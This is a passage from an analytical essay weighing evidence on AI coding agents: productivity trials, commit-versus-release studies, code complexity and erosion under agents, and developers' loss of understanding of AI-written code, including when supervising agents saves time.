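In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

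For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five that AI would speed up, the trial includes only seven tasks, and the measured saving falls to 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with slower work without AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

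METR found that developers had trouble saying how long a task had taken when they did other work while an agent ran. A developer might give an agent a task, spend 40 minutes on something else, and then read the result for 5. The time spent on the task is then 5 or 45 minutes, depending on whether the agent's running time counts.

Because of these problems, METR (2026) considers its estimate likely to be a lower bound on the time AI saved. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to work out how much higher the true figure might be. It estimated a saving of 6% across the whole dataset, 12% for tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

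TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing from the data, and that AI would have helped those about as much as it helped the best cases observed. This gave an estimate of 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't present the estimate as a best guess. But it could still be too low, because the data may not include any tasks like the one that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

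### What METR has measured since

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one.

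The participants in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so these self-reports are weak evidence. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about that result.

METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do each piece of successful work by hand. The ratio of this estimate to the time the staff had spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds, partly because the model tended to overestimate the time needed by hand.

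The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. This fits the jsdom maintainer's plan and suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time may miss part of the gain. But running several agents may not have caused the difference, since the seven people differ in many other ways.

METR's newest experiment gives every participant a model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A stronger model therefore seems to save time over a weaker one, at least on a task where success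 can be timed. The pilot can't show how either model compares with working by hand, or how much either would help in a mature codebase.

### More commits than releases

Even when an owner saves time writing code, users may not get much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

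| AI tools in use | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| All of these and agents that work by themselves | 180% |

With all three, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, but releases rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues think human work between writing the code and releasing it limits the gains. Somebody still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide that a version is ready. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution between AI output and human work, 0.25, which means that more of one can't easily make up for less of the other.

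A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows what this means. Set coding and human work both to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration). Output is then:

```
output = (0.5 × coding^-3 + 0.5 × human^-3)^(-1/3)
```

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises by 24%, compared with 26% if coding were unlimited. Under these assumptions, an owner who already has a fast agent gains almost nothing from a faster one unless the human work speeds up too.

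Other things could also explain the gap between the two figures. Developers may split the same work into more commits, or start projects they never finish. A mature library that releases a version every three months may keep to that schedule and put more into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. But the researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces without any increase in total use, so at least some of the extra software seems to have had little value.

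In their figures, autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by 20%. Together these compound to 32%, about as much as the total effect of all three kinds of tool. Agents given free rein, the third kind, therefore seem to have added commits but few or no releases. They were also the newest, so it may have been too early to see their effect.

There is more direct evidence of a bottleneck at review, which He and colleagues' company eased by properly reviewing fewer changes. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies as they adopted AI tools. Pull requests rose by 23% after companies introduced agents, but the time to review and merge one rose by 49%, from about 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers also asked for changes nearly twice as often,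 according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The companies didn't complete significantly more of the tasks and features they were tracking.

The delay also means that developers who time only their own work can miss much of the extra work an agent creates. If an agent saves its user an hour but a colleague spends an extra hour reviewing the result, the team saves no time.

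### When supervision pays for itself

None of these studies compares supervised editing with free-rein execution. They compare AI with no AI, newer tools with older ones, or developers and companies before and after they adopted AI. An owner has to estimate the rest, and a simple formula shows which quantities matter:

```
time saved = writing - (prompting + waiting + reading + repair)
```

Writing is the time the owner would need to make the change by hand, including learning how the surrounding code works. Waiting counts only if the owner can't do other useful work in the meantime. Repair is all the time the owner spends correcting the draft. Supervision saves time if the total is positive.

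The minutes in this table are invented:

| | Familiar code, weaker agent | Familiar code, stronger agent | Unfamiliar code, weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Prompting | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Waiting | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Reading | 6 | 6 | 25 |
| Repair | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| **Time saved** | **−4** | **4** | **30** |

In the first column, an owner who knows the code loses four minutes by using the agent and would do better to type the change by hand. With a stronger agent, the same owner saves a little time while reading just as much. A similar improvement in agents could explain why developers were slower with AI in early 2025 and probably faster a year later.

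The saving is largest for unfamiliar code, but that figure is also the least certain because it depends on the owner being able to judge the diff after 25 minutes of reading. If the owner first has to learn how the module works, reading might take 55 minutes, which would eliminate the saving. An owner who stops at 25 minutes may be saving time by missing something they needed to know.

Free rein removes most of the reading and some of the prompting, and the owner can do other work while the agent runs. But mistakes that a reader would have caught now have to be found and fixed later. Reading a diff saves time overall if:

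```
reading time < chance that reading catches a fault × time the fault would cost later
```

Suppose that reading a diff in the familiar code, which takes six minutes, catches a fault once in every 20 diffs, and that each fault would take three hours to track down and fix after release. Reading then saves an average of nine minutes of repair work per diff, which is more than the six it takes. If agents improve until reading catches a fault in only one of every 100 diffs, it saves less than two minutes of repair work per diff, and the owner would save time by not reading.

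At a rate of one fault in 100, reading saves time only if a missed fault would waste more than ten hours. A fault like the thirty-second default could waste far more than that if the owner counts the time of everyone whose program it broke.

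## What happens to the code and to its owner's understanding over months

The break-even rule for reading a diff accounts only for the faults in that diff. Over many changes, the code can also get steadily harder to work on, and its owner can lose track of how it works, even while every test passes.

### Projects before and after Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for the first of these problems in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but used the same main programming language and had similar recent activity.

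Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. Suppose a project's warnings rise from 100 to 150 after it adopts Cursor, while those of similar projects rise from 100 to 120. Twenty of the new warnings would probably have appeared anyway, so the method attributes only 30 to Cursor. It assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without Cursor. Nobody can check this directly, but the two groups' trends before adoption didn't differ significantly.

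The gain in speed was brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14% in the second, then returned to about their expected level. Warnings from SonarQube, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose and stayed higher. Its complexity score, which estimates how hard the code is to follow, did the same.

Three of the same researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, then studied agents that submit whole pull requests. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separates projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that had already used an AI code editor. The table gives average changes after adoption. An asterisk marks changes that weren't statistically significant.

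| | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

Complexity rose in all three groups, even the one that did not speed up. In the Cursor study by He, Miller and colleagues, much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from the code getting longer. After adjusting for code length and the pace of work, they found no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

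They also found that extra complexity slowed later work. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's boost, so a 42% rise can't explain why the boost vanished within two months. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less.

These results apply only loosely to a twenty-year-old program. The median Cursor project was under a year and a half old and had three contributors, though very active projects showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In the later study, complexity in the projects with an AI editor was already elevated two months before their first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused all of the 43%. Neither study recorded how closely anyone read the code.

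### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do to code when nobody reads it. Agents wrote 36 programs from scratch and kept extending them, over three to eight rounds per program. In each round, the agent got its own earlier code and a description of the next feature, but no previous conversation and no access to the tests.

In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. In later rounds, it adds support for other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that assumes Python in every part of the first version has to undo those assumptions in the second round.

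The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity found in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

```
weight = C × √(lines of code)
erosion = weight of functions with C above 10 / weight of all functions
```

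C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through it. Suppose a program has ten functions, each with 16 lines and a C of 5, and one function with 100 lines and a C of 20. Each small function weighs 20 and the large one weighs 200, so erosion is 200 / 400, or 0.5.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions above the threshold went from about 4 to 24. No agent passed every test in every round of any problem, and the best one, GPT-5.5, passed all its tests in only 14.8% of rounds. (An unrepaired mistake counts again in later rounds, because the old tests still apply.)

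Newer models were cleaner at one company but not at the other:

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 473 open-source Python projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The figures for the models are averages over all rounds. The benchmark has no results for later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The open-source projects decayed too, with erosion rising in 53% of them, but more slowly. The exact difference in pace means little, because each benchmark round adds a whole feature to a small program, while the researchers sampled the projects' commits at random.

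A prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid reduced initial erosion by 34% to 58% in code from three GPT models. In most cases the code then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the prompt, although GPT-5.4's code ended up better than it began.

All of these programs were new. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark based on the histories of mature open-source projects. In it, agents built on their own changes across 98 milestones, and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

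### How one flaw becomes many

Agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, as Lopopolo's team discovered, so an early flaw can multiply.

Suppose `get()` in the HTTP library mishandles empty replies. An agent adding `post()` copies the faulty lines, and agents in later sessions copy them into `put()` and `delete()`. When a user reports the problem with `post()`, an agent may fix it there and leave the bug in the other three.

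Agents that copy existing code can increase the number of flaws without making the code worse on average. If 10 of 100 functions contain a flaw and agents add 400 functions by copying existing ones at random, about 40 of the new ones will contain it. The share is still about 10%, but someone now has to find and repair about 50 functions instead of 10. Agents copy good patterns too, which is one reason to clean up a folder before giving an agent free rein in it.

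Agents also tend to add to a structure when they should reorganise it. In one of the benchmark's problems, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never wrote a shared helper. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) noticed the same tendency, even when the agent "wrote that structure itself".

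Supervised editing could contribute to this. An owner who asks for the smallest diff gets fewer unrequested changes, but the smallest diff is often one more branch in a function that is already too long. Someone then has to reorganise the function as a separate task.

The evidence that flaws multiply is stronger where nobody reviews the code. Duplication nearly doubled over the rounds of the benchmark, but neither field study found a significant rise in duplicated lines.

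### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code that exists and the code its owner can explain. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that heavy use of AI need not create much of it, because a developer can delegate a lot and still check and explain the results. A single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot of debt.

Comprehension debt may go unnoticed until somebody has to change the code. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a study of students' project diaries, describes some students who committed AI-written code without knowing why it worked and got stuck when they needed to modify it.

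Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the gap directly. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, and in a third the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

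| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with the model | 80% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

On these small tasks, using the model saved about ten minutes of writing, and looking for faults afterwards took only 30 seconds longer. But participants looked for the faults in the same session, while they still remembered some of the code.

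The last row is the most relevant to free rein, because code that an agent merges unread is new to its owner. Participants took twice as long to find a fault in unseen code as in code they had prompted for, even though ten of them admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described this approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

People may understand their code less well after using a coding agent than after using a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 54 students in which those who built a website with an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. The experiment closest to work on a mature codebase is *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), in which 15 participants worked on unfamiliar existing code. GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the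 code.

### Anthropic's experiment on learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

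The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because the other group had run into more errors and had to solve them alone. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

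| How they used it | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
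| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The first three ways preserved learning, and the first took only a few minutes longer than handing everything over. But two people are too few to justify recommending a method. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, the experiment establishes the average effect of AI, but the comparison between the six groups is only descriptive.

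More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, though Anthropic's own summary calls them "mostly junior". The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so an experienced owner can't assume that the result applies only to beginners.

The result applies to an owner who adopts a new library or takes over a module from a colleague who has left. It is much weaker evidence about code the owner already knows. There, the danger is that agents change the code until the owner's knowledge is out of date, which a quiz taken right after a short task can't measure. The experiment also used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents because people spend less time thinking about what to ask.

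Most of the evidence on effects over months comes from personal accounts. *Comprehension Debt*, by the programmer lucapette, describes three months of letting agents do nearly all the typing. After three or four commits, lucapette would notice a method and not know why the agent had put it there. lucapette's remedy is to stop adding features, read the code, and leave questions and instructions in it as TODO comments. An agent works through these, and lucapette repeats the process until none are left.

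lucapette claims to end up knowing the code as well as if they had typed it all, which nobody has tested. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggest similar remedies, such as regular walkthroughs of AI-heavy changes or having a model quiz developers on their own code.

### If only agents need to read the code

Defenders of free rein can accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't matter. Readable code is valuable mainly because people have had to maintain it. If agents do the maintenance, only they need to understand the code, and they can read a 240-line function in seconds. Owners of old programs have always relied on code that nobody left on the team could explain, and an agent that explains any file on request may leave them better informed than before. Clean-up can run on a schedule, as it does at OpenAI, and next year's models can tidy up the code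 that agents write now.

He, Miller and colleagues concede part of this, since complexity scores were designed for code that people write and may penalise patterns that machines can easily check. Some teams already have AI check the code. One developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it", and that the AI also fixes the bug and runs the regression tests.

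The benchmark results give the argument some support. If tangled code hindered agents, the prompt that produced cleaner code should have helped them in later rounds. With that prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. However, the extra instructions may have distracted it from the task, and eight rounds may be too few for cleaner code to help.

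Other results suggest the opposite. Agents got the main features right about 65% of the time in the first round but only 36% in the last, and the cost of a round more than doubled. The later features may have been harder, so this doesn't show that the state of the code caused either change.

Scheduled clean-up has had no comparable test. The benchmark included no clean-up rounds, and OpenAI's account describes a codebase less than a year old. An agent can safely merge two identical helper functions if the tests are good, but it can't tell from the code whether something like the two-second pause before reconnecting is unnecessary or a precaution.

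### When a person still has to step in

The argument also assumes that the owner can always hand a problem back to an agent. In an outage, an agent may well search the logs faster than anyone on the team, but if it can't find the cause or the model is unavailable, somebody has to debug code they may never have read. Six participants in Oertel and colleagues' study described getting stuck in loops of pasting in an error message, receiving new code, and finding that it failed too.

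None of the studies measured whether outages last longer when the owner hasn't read the code. The experiments offer only indirect evidence. People found faults more slowly in code they hadn't seen, and those who learned with AI did worst on debugging.

Someone also has to decide whether a security report describes a real problem and how urgent it is. Michels and colleagues report that Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, had to close its bug bounty programme after six years because AI-generated reports were taking up so much of the maintainers' time. He also said that AI in skilled hands had found deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools had missed. His experience shows that sorting these reports takes a lot of human judgement, but it doesn't show that owners who have read all their code judge them better.

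The most direct evidence concerns changes of direction, which the later rounds of the benchmark often require. Agents that had to build on their own early decisions usually failed some of the tests. Bun's agents made a drastic change with some regressions, but it was a port, which is supposed to keep the program's behaviour the same.

When the code's behaviour has to change, someone must also decide which users to disappoint. An agent could find every place where the HTTP library lets a request wait indefinitely, but the owner must decide whether to stop supporting the people who rely on that.
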